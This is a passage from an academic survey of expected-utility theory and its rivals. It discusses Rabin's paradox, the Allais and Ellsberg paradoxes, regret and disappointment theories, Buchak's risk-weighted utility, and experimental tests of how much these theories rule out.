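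(w + 110)(w − 100) < w²

which means that her total wealth is less than $1,100. Very few people are that poor by Bernoulli's standard, because he counted the ability to earn as part of wealth, even for a beggar. He also noticed that when the stakes are tiny compared with a person's fortune, she can simply go by the average payout.

So the theory makes the definite prediction that people will be almost indifferent to small risks. Rabin thinks this is plainly false, though he accepts that diminishing utility probably explains much of our aversion to large financial risks. Someone who defends the theory only as a norm can agree with him and call it a mistake to refuse the small bet, but someone who wants it to predict what people do needs another reply.

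### Gains and losses instead of wealth

Cox and Sadiraj point out that the axioms don't specify what the prizes are. Rabin treats them as levels of total wealth, but they could be gains and losses. In their example, a gain of *y* dollars has a utility of *y*^0.9, and each dollar lost lowers utility by 0.9. Someone with this function won't risk $100 for less than about $149, however rich she is. Yet she will risk $1,680 for $3,412. We can no longer use her refusals at different levels of wealth to learn about different parts of one long curve, so the second step of the proof fails.

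If only gains and losses matter, however, the theory no longer implies that a pauper and a rich man should value the lottery ticket differently. Cox and Sadiraj therefore propose a utility function that depends on both initial wealth and the change in wealth. But without some rule connecting the utility curves for different levels of wealth, we can't infer from a person's choices when she is poor what she should do when she is rich.

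It also lets us treat the same final sum as two outcomes, such as "$1,000 after losing $100" and "$1,000 after gaining $100". A realist about utility can accept this redescription if the loss itself matters to the person. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, deny that the result is still expected utility. They call it reference dependence, meaning that people judge outcomes against a starting point, usually what they have now.

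Bleichrodt and colleagues varied how people saw a bet of winning €11 or losing €10, to separate the possible reasons for refusing it. They attribute the refusals entirely to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than one values equal gains, and found that the curvature of utility played no part.

Suppose someone refuses the bet when we describe it as a possible gain or loss, but accepts it when we describe it by her final bank balance. If the norm concerns what she will own, one of her choices is a mistake. Both choices can satisfy a norm on which her starting point matters, but that norm rules out less.

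Cox and Sadiraj add that loss aversion can't solve every problem of this kind. They describe a different pattern of caution, involving only bets in which nobody loses anything. If people showed this pattern, many rival theories would also have absurd implications, but Cox and Sadiraj leave open whether people do.

### Does anyone refuse at every level of wealth?

Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, tested the theorem's premise on 590 students at Georgia State University. Each student made 28 choices between a sure sum and a gamble with a slightly higher average. One choice was between $15 for certain and an even chance of $7 or $25. Another, between $135 for certain and an even chance of $127 or $145, had the same possible gain and loss relative to a larger sure sum.

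Harrison and colleagues estimate that students took the safe option 68% of the time when it was $15 and 33% of the time when it was $135. They conclude that the premise is false for these students, so the absurd predictions don't follow.

The premise needn't hold at every level of wealth, though. Rabin calculates that if someone refuses to risk $100 for $125 whenever she has less than $100,000, then with $90,000 she must refuse to risk $600 for $36 billion.

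The students' choices also do not support a utility curve over total wealth. They came to the laboratory with different amounts of money, and an extra $120 is small compared with most people's lifetime earnings. To fit these choices, each student's curve would have to bend sharply just above whatever she owned that day. It seems more likely that the students were comparing the sums on the screen with one another, or with getting nothing. Bleichrodt and colleagues also argue that if most people who are €11 richer than you refuse a bet, you would probably refuse it too if you were €11 richer.

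### One bet at a time

A colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson refused an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200, but would have accepted a hundred such bets together. In 1963 Samuelson showed that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach must also refuse the hundred. After 99 bets he would refuse another, whatever he had won or lost, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Yet the hundred bets have an average gain of $5,000 and only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money.

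Rabin suggests that people tend to judge risky choices in isolation. They might refuse one such bet on each of a hundred days but accept all hundred if offered them together. A defender of the norm can then say that the colleague was right to accept the hundred bets and wrong to refuse the single one, because he will face many more small risks in his life.

But thinking about one bet at a time doesn't by itself explain why he refused. On any plausible curve over total wealth, a single bet risking $100 to win $200 is attractive. He must also have ignored his existing wealth, so this explanation depends on the utility of gains and losses. To predict choices, it also needs a rule for which bets people will consider together. If we decide which bets they grouped only after seeing what they choose, we can explain a refusal by saying they separated the bets and an acceptance by saying they combined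 them.

### Is a curve an attitude to risk?

Some critics think a concave curve would be the wrong explanation even if it fitted people's choices. Stefánsson imagines two people who insist that every pound is worth the same to them. One is eager to take an even chance of winning or losing £100, and the other refuses. They say they simply feel differently about taking risks.

Suppose two people say that a second £100 matters as much to them as the first, but one of them refuses a fair bet. If their utility is really proportional to money, expected-utility theory requires both to be indifferent to the bet. The theory can represent the refusal by giving that person a concave utility curve, but this implies that the second £100 matters less to her than the first, which she denies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern recognised this limit, writing that a "specific utility of gambling" could not be formulated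 within their theory without contradiction.

A constructivist about utility can answer that if a concave curve fits a person's choices, it makes no difference whether she refuses a gamble because extra money matters less to her or because she dislikes risk. Friedman, Savage and Harsanyi defended expected-utility theory this way.

This answer makes the theory less useful for explanation and advice. We can't say that she refused the bet *because* of her curve if the curve is only a record of such refusals. And if an adviser recommends a risky pension because it has the highest expected utility for her, he needs utilities that don't already depend on her preferences between risky pensions. The economist Ken Binmore defends the theory in the opposite way, arguing that the curve bears on choices without risk only because it leaves out any pleasure in gambling.

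Some attitudes to risk can be part of the outcome. If someone hates the suspense of a gamble, "£100 after an anxious wait" is worse for her than £100, and we could check whether she minds the gamble less when she learns the result at once. But she may dislike the gamble without feeling any suspense, because she gives more weight to the worse result.

The constructivist's answer assumes that this attitude leads to the same choices as a concave curve. For a single gamble it may. Suppose Bea values every pound equally, but gives the worse result of any even gamble three times as much weight as the better one. She values an even chance of £0 or £100 at

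0.75·0 + 0.25·100 = £25

which is exactly what the woman with the square-root curve would say. Bea also values an even chance of £0 or £25 at £6.25, as that woman does. But she values an even chance of £25 or £100 at £43.75, and an even chance of £6.25 or £43.75 at about £15.63. Any utility curve that fits her first three answers requires the last to be £25. So even a defender who treats utility as nothing more than an index can't represent Bea as maximising expected utility, unless he redescribes her outcomes.

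## Preferences that no utility curve can represent: Allais and risk-weighted utility

It took four answers to show that no utility curve fits Bea, who gives the worse result of an even gamble three times the weight of the better one. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais found a pattern of choices that no utility curve fits and that takes only two answers to show. He thought a sensible person could choose this way, so he was objecting to expected-utility theory as a norm, not just as a description of what people do.

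### Allais's two choices

The sums are in millions of francs. In the first choice, the options are

- A: 100 for certain
- B: a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of nothing

In the second choice, they are

- C: an 11% chance of 100, and otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of 500, and otherwise nothing

Allais recommended A and D. B pays more on average, but A makes you rich for certain, and you may not want to risk that. In the second choice you will probably get nothing whichever you choose, so you may as well try for the much larger prize at nearly the same odds.

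If someone who maximises expected utility prefers A to B, then

u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0)

Now subtract 0.89·u(100) from both sides and add 0.89·u(0):

0.89·u(0) + 0.11·u(100) > 0.90·u(0) + 0.10·u(500)

The left side is now the expected utility of C and the right side is that of D, so she must also prefer C to D. This proof assumes nothing about the shape of her utility curve, so she can't choose both A and D, however quickly extra money loses its value for her.

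We can also let a ball from an urn of 100 decide what each option pays.

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

On balls 12–100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. On the other eleven balls, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. The sure-thing principle therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. Baccelli and Mongin point out that Allais described lotteries without an urn, so his target was, strictly speaking, the independence axiom. The urn matters because a single draw determines what both options in a choice would pay.

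Allais also argued, more abstractly, that the effect on us of an extra 1% chance of getting nothing could reasonably depend on the other chances around it. B's chance of nothing is one percentage point higher than A's, and D's is one point higher than C's. In B that 1% is the only chance of nothing, while in D it is added to an 89% chance. Expected-utility theory doesn't allow this dependence, because each outcome contributes its own term to the sum whatever the other terms are.

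### Regret

People usually defend the sure-thing principle by redescribing the outcome of drawing ball 11. Someone who chose B and drew that ball would bitterly regret turning down 100 million. Someone who chose D would regret her choice less, since she was likely to get nothing whichever option she took. If "nothing with regret" and "nothing without regret" are different outcomes, B and D no longer match on ball 11, and the principle doesn't apply.

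Baccelli and Mongin reply that this redescription leaves out other regrets. Someone who chose A will also regret it if one of balls 1–10 comes up, because B would have paid 500 million. We need a rule that counts every regret, and they begin with one that picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose that nothing, 100 million and 500 million have utilities of 0, 10 and 13. Her largest possible regret is 3 if she chooses A and 10 if she chooses B, so she takes A. The figures for C and D are also 3 and 10, so she takes C.

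More sophisticated rules of this kind have the same result. They compare what the two options pay on each ball, and on balls 12–100 there is nothing to regret because either both pay 100 or both pay nothing. Regret theories of the usual kind therefore obey the sure-thing principle, so they can't produce Allais's choices.

Baccelli and Mongin allow one exception, the regret theory that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, which can produce these preferences if a separate draw determines each option's result. To illustrate, we can square the difference in utility between the two results, so that large regrets count disproportionately. We then multiply each square by the probability of that pair of results and add it to the score of the option that did better.

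| Comparison | One draw settles both options | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A ahead by 0.1 | A ahead by 0.1 |
| C against D | C ahead by 0.1 | D ahead by 5.2 |

When one draw decides both lotteries, C pays 100 whenever D pays 500, so she can miss only 3 units by choosing C. With separate draws, there is an 8.9% chance that C pays nothing when D would have paid 500. She then misses 13 units, which is 169 when squared. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) has a similar result for a related puzzle, in which most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. There too, a utility function that includes regret can fit the typical choices if the lotteries are independent.

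This explanation has content, because it predicts that she will switch from D to C once she learns that a single ball settles both. If she doesn't switch, regret isn't her reason. But it can also lead to circular preferences. Suppose three tickets pay 1, 2 or 3 units of utility depending on which of three equally likely colours comes up:

| Ticket | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 |
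| Second | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The first ticket beats the second under the squaring rule because it wins by 2 on one colour and loses by 1 on the other two, and 2² is more than 1² + 1². In the same way, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. To make these preferences transitive, a defender would have to include the rejected ticket in each outcome, as we did with Herb's shares.

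### Disappointment

You feel regret when another option would have paid more than you got, and disappointment when your own option would have paid more if you had been luckier. B pays 139 million on average and D pays 50 million, so getting nothing is more disappointing after choosing B.

Baccelli and Mongin use a formula that the decision theorist David Bell published in 1988. It subtracts an amount from the utility of each result, and this amount grows as the result falls further below the option's average payment. They claim that a very cautious person, who judges each option by its worst value, will choose A and D. This seems to be a mistake, because C pays only 11 million on average. Getting nothing from C is therefore less disappointing than getting nothing from D, so the cautious person should take C.

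Their conclusion still holds if we average the values instead. Suppose the utilities are still 0, 10 and 13, and a result loses one further unit of value for her for every unit it falls short of the option's expected utility.

| Option | Expected utility | Average cost of disappointment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 10.2 | 0.28 | 9.92 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.979 | 0.121 |
| D | 1.3 | 1.17 | 0.13 |

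She now chooses A and D, as Allais did. But she violates the sure-thing principle for sums of money, because what balls 12–100 pay affects how disappointing it is to draw ball 11. Baccelli and Mongin's dilemma is that a worked-out theory of regret normally satisfies the principle but doesn't allow Allais's choices, while a theory of disappointment allows the choices but violates the principle.

A defender can escape the dilemma by denying that the principle was ever about sums of money. Suppose he counts "nothing, after an option worth 10.2" as an outcome of its own. The totals in the table are then ordinary expected utilities, and the principle holds for these finer outcomes, though it no longer applies to Allais's choices. The theory still rules some things out, as long as the penalty for disappointment is the same for every gamble. With these utilities, each unit of shortfall has to lower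 her utility by between about 0.71 and 1.05 units, so her answers to a few more questions could refute the theory.

On the realist reading of utility, he must also show that she would really be disappointed. Suppose the money will appear in her bank account and she will forget the draw. If she still prefers A and D, she isn't trying to avoid disappointment.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a puzzle about unknown probabilities. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which may be black or yellow, and one ball is drawn at random. Many people would rather win $100 if the ball is red than if it is black, but would rather win on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The only possible results are $100 and nothing, so the shape of a utility curve can't matter. The first preference implies that they think red is more likely than black, and the second implies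 the reverse. The two pairs of bets differ only in what yellow pays, which is the same for both bets in each pair, so these preferences also violate the sure-thing principle.

Baccelli and Mongin judge redescription more favourably in Ellsberg's case, and let it come close to passing their test. Their reason is that a single curve can produce both of Ellsberg's preferences, and this curve belongs to second-order expected utility, an established generalisation of Savage's theory. We can number the balls, so that ball 1 is red and balls 2 and 3 may each be black or yellow, and treat which ball is drawn separately from what colours the balls are. Suppose the four possible urns are equally likely. Red then has a 1/3 chance of winning in every urn, while black has a 2/3 chance in one, 1/3 in two and none in the last. If we take the square root of each chance and then average over the urns, red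 scores 0.58 and black 0.49, while "black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.80, as Ellsberg's preferences require. But the sure-thing principle then holds for the possible urns and not for the colour of the ball.

### Weighting results by rank

Lara Buchak argues that Allais's choices are rational and that expected-utility theory is wrong to forbid them. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, she explains that her own theory involves three attitudes. Utilities measure how much a person values each outcome, probabilities measure how likely she thinks each state is, and a risk function measures how much she takes the worse states into account compared with the better ones.

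To calculate an option's risk-weighted expected utility (REU), we list its outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. We start with the utility of the worst, which she is certain to get at least. Then we add each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here P₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, and so on. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(P) = P for every probability P, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

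Buchak's example is Rhoda, whose risk function squares probabilities. Squaring the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome gives the chance of doing so twice, so Rhoda values an option at what she would get on average if she had to play it twice and keep the worse result. The same function gives Bea's weights for even gambles, since the square of 1/2 is 1/4.

Suppose Rhoda's utilities for nothing, 100 million and 500 million are 0, 1 and 2.

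| Option | Expected utility | Rhoda's REU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.89·1 + 0.10·2 = 1.09 | 0.99²·1 + 0.10²·1 = 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11·1 = 0.11 | 0.11²·1 = 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10·2 = 0.20 | 0.10²·2 = 0.02 |

She chooses A and D, and she doesn't need to feel any regret or disappointment.

The economist John Quiggin had proposed the same formula in 1982 to describe how people behave. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, summarises Buchak's argument for it as a norm. Someone choosing a means to her ends must count every improvement in a possible outcome in the option's favour, so r must always rise with the probability. But nothing about means and ends requires her to weight the improvement in exact proportion to its probability.

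The REU rule allows more preferences than the EU rule, but it still excludes many. Rhoda never prefers an option that pays less than another on every ball. Changing what balls 12–100 pay can change her preference only if it changes how those balls rank among an option's results. They give the middle result of B when they pay 100, and the worst result of D when they pay nothing. But if they pay 500 in both options and we raise this to 1,000, they give the best result before and after, so her preference has to stay the same.

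*Rational risk-aversion* (2024) objects that the REU rule violates an axiom called betweenness. If you are indifferent between two options, this axiom requires you to be equally indifferent to letting a coin choose between them. Bea is indifferent between £25 and an even chance of £0 or £100. But if a coin decides which of these she gets, she has a 3/4 chance of at least £25 and a 1/4 chance of £100, which she values at

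(3/4)²·25 + (1/4)²·75 = £18.75

So she would pay more than £6 to avoid a coin flip between two things she likes equally. The flip is riskier than the £25 but less risky than the ticket, and it's hard to see why it should be so much worse than either.

The article also criticises both expected utility and REU for not allowing a person's attitude to risk to depend on how much is at stake. It defends weighted-linear utility theory, which gives each outcome a weight that depends on how good it is and uses that weight to adjust the outcome's probability before averaging. If "nothing" has a weight of 11 and each prize a weight of 1, the scores for A, B, C and D are 1, 0.991, 0.011 and 0.02, which gives Allais's choices. This average also satisfies betweenness.

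Easwaran instead loosens Buchak's rule by allowing infinite weights. Someone could then give absolute priority to the worst possible result while still treating better chances of every other result as an improvement. Each of these theories counts as rational some people who are irrational under the expected-utility rule, either by ruling out less than that rule does or by ruling out different things.

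### Moving the weights into the outcomes

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks we can accept Rhoda's preferences and keep the expected-utility rule. One of his reasons is that an option's value should be an estimate of how good the option will turn out to be. Suppose one bet pays 100 units if a coin lands heads and another pays 100 if it lands tails. An EU maximiser values each at 50 and Rhoda values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other nothing. If we measure inaccuracy by the sum of squared errors, the EU maximiser's is 50² + 50² = 5,000 and Rhoda's is 75² + 25² = 6,250, so her estimates are less accurate.

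Buchak answers that Rhoda has no reason to treat all errors alike, because she cares more about being right when the result is bad. Buchak also denies that we need estimates from decision theory. We need a ranking of options, and the dispute is over whether the EU rule ranks them correctly.

Pettigrew's proposal for reconciling the two sides is in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) and in an article from 2015, *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*. He attaches utility to an outcome together with the option that produced it, so that "100 million by way of B" is a different outcome from "100 million by way of A". To find its utility:

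1. Take the weight that Rhoda's rule gives to the result.
2. Divide this weight by the result's probability.
3. Multiply by the utility of getting the same result for certain.

In option B, this gives

| Result | Rhoda's weight | Weight ÷ probability | Utility for certain | Utility by way of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.10² = 0.01 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.99² − 0.10² = 0.9701 | 1.09 | 1 | 1.09 |
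| Nothing | 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 | 1.99 | 0 | 0 |

B's ordinary expected utility is then 0.10·0.2 + 0.89·1.09 + 0.01·0 = 0.9901, the same score it had under Buchak's rule. Rhoda now counts as an EU maximiser, but winning 500 million has a utility of only 0.2, compared with 1.09 for winning 100 million in the same lottery.

Pettigrew finds this sort of result reasonable. Rhoda wants good outcomes, but she also cares how sure she was of getting them, and if she wins the top prize, she knows she was very lucky.

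Pettigrew's construction is less empty than the table that made Herb a maximiser. Outcomes like "100 million by way of B" each occur in only one option, so if we could give them any utilities we liked, we could represent any consistent ranking of the options. Pettigrew instead requires all these utilities to come from a single risk function. As a result, his theory keeps the expected-utility formula but takes its content from Buchak's rule, and it permits exactly the preferences that her theory permits.

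Buchak had argued in her 2013 book that no construction like this could be consistent, because when two results have the same utility it is arbitrary which of them ranks higher. Pettigrew solves this by treating results with the same utility together, and Buchak accepts his solution. She had also objected that reasoning about means and ends requires us to value the ends separately from the means. Pettigrew answers with an example from Bernard Williams. You may reasonably think a prisoner's death worse if you shot him than if someone else did, so it can be rational to care how an outcome came about. But while most people can explain why they would mind being the killer, it is much harder to explain why 500 million francs should be worth less than 100 million.

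Buchak's new objection is that we can't take these utilities seriously even as a ranking. The zero on a utility scale is arbitrary, so we can subtract 1 from all of Rhoda's original utilities without changing her preferences.

| Utilities of nothing, 100 and 500 for certain | Utilities by way of B |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1.09, 0.2 |
| −1, 0, 1 | −1.99, 0, 0.1 |

100 million by way of B is better than 500 million by way of B in the top row, but worse in the bottom row. If there is a fact about which of these Rhoda would prefer, Pettigrew's numbers can't reflect it. Buchak adds that a constructivist should be dissatisfied too, because the numbers don't correspond to any recognisable feature of Rhoda's preferences.

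A defender could avoid this objection by subtracting the same amount from each of B's utilities instead of multiplying them. B has an expected utility of 1.09 and an REU of 0.9901, so the risk lowers its value for Rhoda by 0.0999. Subtracting 0.0999 from the utility of each outcome gives 1.9001, 0.9001 and −0.0999. B's expected utility then equals its REU, and the outcomes stay in their natural order wherever we put the zero. These numbers are also easier to interpret, because we can read the 0.0999 as the badness of running the risk itself, which Rhoda bears whichever ball she draws.

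### Minding the risk itself

The philosopher Paul Weirich has argued since the 1980s that the description of an option's outcomes should include the option's risk. He is a realist about utility, so he means this as a claim about what people want. Someone who chooses B risks getting nothing, and she may dislike running that risk even if she wins.

Rhoda may not dislike the risk. Suppose she has won 500 million through B, and we ask her whether she would have liked the money better as a gift. If she says no, the risk doesn't make her outcome worse, and she only gives bad results extra weight when choosing. Weirich's description is then false of her, even if it fits her choices. A constructivist, who asks only whether a description fits the choices, can still use it but has no reason to prefer it to Buchak's.

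In a theory published in 2017, Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson allow unrealised possibilities to matter in themselves. On their view, getting nothing when you could have had 100 million for certain may be worse than getting nothing when you would probably have got nothing anyway, even if you feel no regret. They extend Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which people can value the truth of any proposition, to propositions about what would have happened. In later work they suggest that people can also care about chances, so that raising your chance of a fortune from 99% to 100% may matter more to you than raising it from 10% to 11%.

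Allais's choices then make sense without a new rule for combining utilities and probabilities. But if every combination of chances can have whatever value we like, any consistent ranking of lotteries will fit, and the independence axiom no longer excludes anything. To keep some content, we would have to limit how the value of a chance can vary, for instance by using the same curve for every prize, and Buchak's risk function is one such limit.

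### Paying to know less

Savage motivated the sure-thing principle with the idea that you shouldn't prefer one option to another if you wouldn't prefer it after learning that an event will happen, and wouldn't after learning that it won't. Liu, in *The sure-thing principle and P2*, shows that Savage's formal axiom is stronger than this informal idea. Rhoda violates both. If she learns that the ball is one of 12–100, A and B are the same to her. If she learns that it is one of 1–11, B offers a 10/11 chance of 500 million, which is worth 2·(10/11)² ≈ 1.65 to her, while A is still worth 1. She therefore prefers A now, even though she wouldn't prefer it after learning which group the ball is in.

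In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, Briggs uses preferences like these to argue that Rhoda will follow bad plans. Suppose we offer her a gift worth 0.005 if she lets us tell her, before she chooses between A and B, whether the ball is numbered from 1 to 11.

| What Rhoda does | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 | REU beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the offer and takes A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
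| Accepts, then takes B if the ball is one of 1–11 | 2.005 | 0.005 | 1.005 | 0.9951 |
| Accepts, then takes A whatever she learns | 1.005 | 1.005 | 1.005 | 1.005 |

If she is a sophisticated chooser, who predicts her own later choices and plans around them, she knows that the information would lead her to take B. So she refuses both the information and the gift, and ends up with 1. Her plan is dominated, because accepting the offer and taking A would have given her 1.005 instead of 1 whichever ball was drawn. An EU maximiser with the same utilities takes B with or without the information, so she accepts the offer and keeps the gift.

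Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a plan when a dominating one is available, but she denies that a sophisticated Rhoda has one available. Sophisticated choice fits a view like Hedden's, on which Rhoda can't now decide what she will do after hearing the news, any more than she can decide what her sister will do. On that view, her loss is bad luck, not irrationality. If we instead think of Rhoda as one agent who acts over time, she can choose resolutely, carry out the third plan and get 1.005.

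Buchak concedes that a theorist who accepts sophisticated choice and also thinks it irrational to follow a dominated plan has to reject REU theory. If Rhoda is resolute instead, then once she knows that the ball is one of 1–11, she has to take an option worth 1 to her when she could have one worth 1.65. Drinking the toxin looked so strange for the same reason.

Peter Hammond made an argument of this kind in 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proved that people who don't maximise expected utility will over time either be inconsistent or fail to judge options by their consequences. Gustafsson's *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* uses such an argument against the preferences in both Allais's and Ellsberg's puzzles. His later book (Gustafsson 2022) uses money pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility theory,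 and includes a chapter against resolute choice. The defence needs that chapter because a resolute Rhoda never follows the dominated plan.

Rhoda does satisfy a simpler form of dominance, because she never prefers a single option that pays less than another on every ball. In 2023 Baccelli and Hartmann proved that Savage's formal axiom is equivalent to a dominance condition. But that condition lets us judge the parts of an option separately, and Rhoda can ask why she should accept it when she thinks the value of a part depends on what it is combined with.

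### Leaving out the rest of life

Briggs also objects that Rhoda loses a useful way of simplifying her decisions. Suppose you are thinking of buying a frozen yoghurt that may be cursed. It may also come with a free topping, which may contain an additive you want to avoid.

| | Topping with additive | Topping without additive | No topping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursed | −50 | −30 | −45 |
| Not cursed | 10 | 30 | 15 |

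An EU maximiser can work out one average for the cursed yoghurt and one for the harmless yoghurt, and then ignore the toppings. Briggs argues that Rhoda can't, because the weight she gives each result depends on how it ranks among all the others.

Buchak shows that this is only partly true. Every cursed result is worse than every harmless one, so Rhoda can evaluate the two groups separately. She can't do the same with "topping" and "no topping", because some results without a topping rank between results with one. Buchak thinks this may even count in favour of the theory, since anyone deciding whether to buy the yoghurt should think first about the curse.

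Her answer works less well for our most common simplification, ignoring everything a decision doesn't affect. Suppose that, whatever Rhoda wins, the rest of her life is equally likely to go well, which adds 5 units, or badly, which subtracts 5.

| Option | REU, ignoring the rest of her life | REU, including it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1.50 |
| B | 0.9901 | −1.46 |
| C | 0.0121 | −2.44 |
| D | 0.02 | −2.39 |

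Rhoda now takes B and D, as an EU maximiser with her utilities would. The chance of winning nothing in B was frightening when it was the only bad possibility, but it hardly matters next to a one-in-two chance of a bad life. Rhoda can separate the good lives from the bad ones, since their results don't overlap, but she can't evaluate the lotteries without considering the rest of her life. An EU maximiser can, because the extra 5 units up or down average out to zero in every option.

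*Risk writ large* makes this problem central to its case against REU theory. Buchak's argument for the theory relies on examples like Allais's, which consider only a few sums of money. But the theory applies to final outcomes, which include everything a person cares about. On one natural way of putting Allais's gambles into that larger setting, the model in Buchak's book is risk-seeking.

The case of Samuelson's colleague, who refused one bet but would have taken a hundred, illustrates the same point but is more favourable to risk-weighted utility. If Rhoda valued each dollar equally, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200 would be worth −$25 to her, so she would refuse it. A hundred such bets together would be worth about $4,150, so she would accept them. Her rule therefore fits both of the colleague's choices. But if Rhoda expects to face many such bets in her life and considers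 them all together, she should also accept the single bet she wanted to refuse.

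## Experiments on what the axioms exclude and whether people endorse them

Buchak's rule lets Rhoda make choices that expected-utility theory forbids, so the rule excludes less. Economists can measure how much less by testing theories on made-up choices as well as real ones.

### Measuring what a theory rules out

In 1991 Reinhard Selten proposed measuring a theory's content by its area, the fraction of possible data sets that fit it. Transitivity allows 24 of the 64 possible patterns of preference over four drinks, so its area is 0.375. Selten scored a theory by its hit rate, the share of real observations that fit, minus its area. If 90% of people had transitive preferences over the four drinks, transitivity would score 0.90 − 0.375 = 0.525. If we may redescribe the drinks for every menu, every possible pattern fits, so the hit rate and the area are both 1 and the score is 0.

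*How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2026) objects that an area ignores how far the excluded data are from the allowed data. Imagine two theories about a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. One says the second number is larger than the first. The other divides the possible pairs into a checkerboard and allows only those on black squares. Both have an area of one half. But every pair is close to some black square, so the data can never be far from what the checkerboard theory allows.

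They measure a theory's restrictiveness in three steps:

1. Generate many artificial data sets at random, within some basic constraints.
2. Fit the theory to each one as closely as possible, and average the remaining error.
3. Divide this by the average error of a simple baseline rule.

A theory that can fit anything scores 0, and one that does no better than the baseline scores 1. The theory about the larger number scores about 0.30 and the checkerboard about 0.02. Fudenberg and colleagues measure success with real data by completeness, the share of the possible improvement on the baseline that a theory achieves.

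They applied both measures to an experiment in which 179 people in Zurich gave certainty equivalents for 25 two-prize lotteries. The baseline rule values a lottery at its average payout. In each of the 1,000 artificial data sets, every certainty equivalent had to lie between the lottery's two prizes, and a lottery with better prizes or better odds had to be worth more. An earlier manuscript, *Measuring Restrictiveness*, lists the results for simpler versions of the theories, including EU with a power function for utility, such as the square root.

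| Theory | Restrictiveness | Share of possible improvement, artificial data | Share of possible improvement, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU with a power curve | 0.91 | 9% | 25% |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.47 | 53% | 27% |
| Prospect theory, one weighting parameter | 0.51 | 49% | 95% |
| Prospect theory, two weighting parameters | 0.28 | 72% | 95% |

Prospect theory is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. For lotteries without monetary losses, its later version has the same formula as Buchak's rule, so the last two rows also describe her theory with curves of a particular shape. Adding one parameter for weighting probabilities to the EU rule loses a lot of content but lets it capture nearly everything predictable in the average answers. Disappointment aversion loses slightly more content, improves the fit very little, and fits real people's answers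 worse than it fits random numbers.

The figure of 0.91 overstates what the axioms exclude, because it is for a version of EU that allows only power utility curves, while the axioms allow any curve. The figure also depends on treating outcomes as sums of money. Pettigrew's version of EU, which builds Buchak's weights into the outcomes, permits exactly what her rule permits, so it would get the same score as her rule.

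A low score doesn't mean that a theory is empty, either. Prospect theory's score of 0.28 doesn't count what the basic constraints already exclude, such as valuing a lottery less when its prizes improve. It scores 0.57 on a set of lotteries with three prizes and 0.83 on a set with six. *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings* (Fudenberg, Gao and You) also finds that models look more restrictive over a continuous range of cases than over a finite set of observations.

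These scores come from fitting each theory's parameters to the data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, instead draws the parameters from values in earlier studies and tests the theories on the same Zurich experiment. EU keeps 85% of the completeness it has when fitted to the data, prospect theory 66% and disappointment aversion 3%. EU's fitted completeness is lower than that of the other two theories, but economists could have achieved most of it with parameters chosen in advance.

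Einsiedler also finds that the formulas of all three theories exclude little conceivable behaviour, and that the parameter values exclude most of the rest. This need not conflict with the 0.91 for EU, because Einsiedler uses a different scale, which compares a theory with the most extreme predictions possible. In one toy example, a rule that always predicts the middle of the range scores only 0.25, although it allows exactly one prediction.

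### How often people make Allais's choices

In Allais's problem, choosing A and D, as Allais recommended, breaks the sure-thing principle, and so does choosing B and C. If people maximised expected utility but sometimes slipped, we would expect both patterns. For example, if they chose A over B 70% of the time and C over D 70% of the time, with independent slips, then 0.7·0.3 = 21% would choose A and D, and 21% would choose B and C. The evidence against expected utility as a description of people's choices is therefore that A and D is much more common than B and C.

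It often isn't. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is fragile. It tends to appear when

- the prizes are large and hypothetical,
- the middle prize is close to the highest one, and
- experimenters state the overall chance of each prize instead of describing a lottery in stages.

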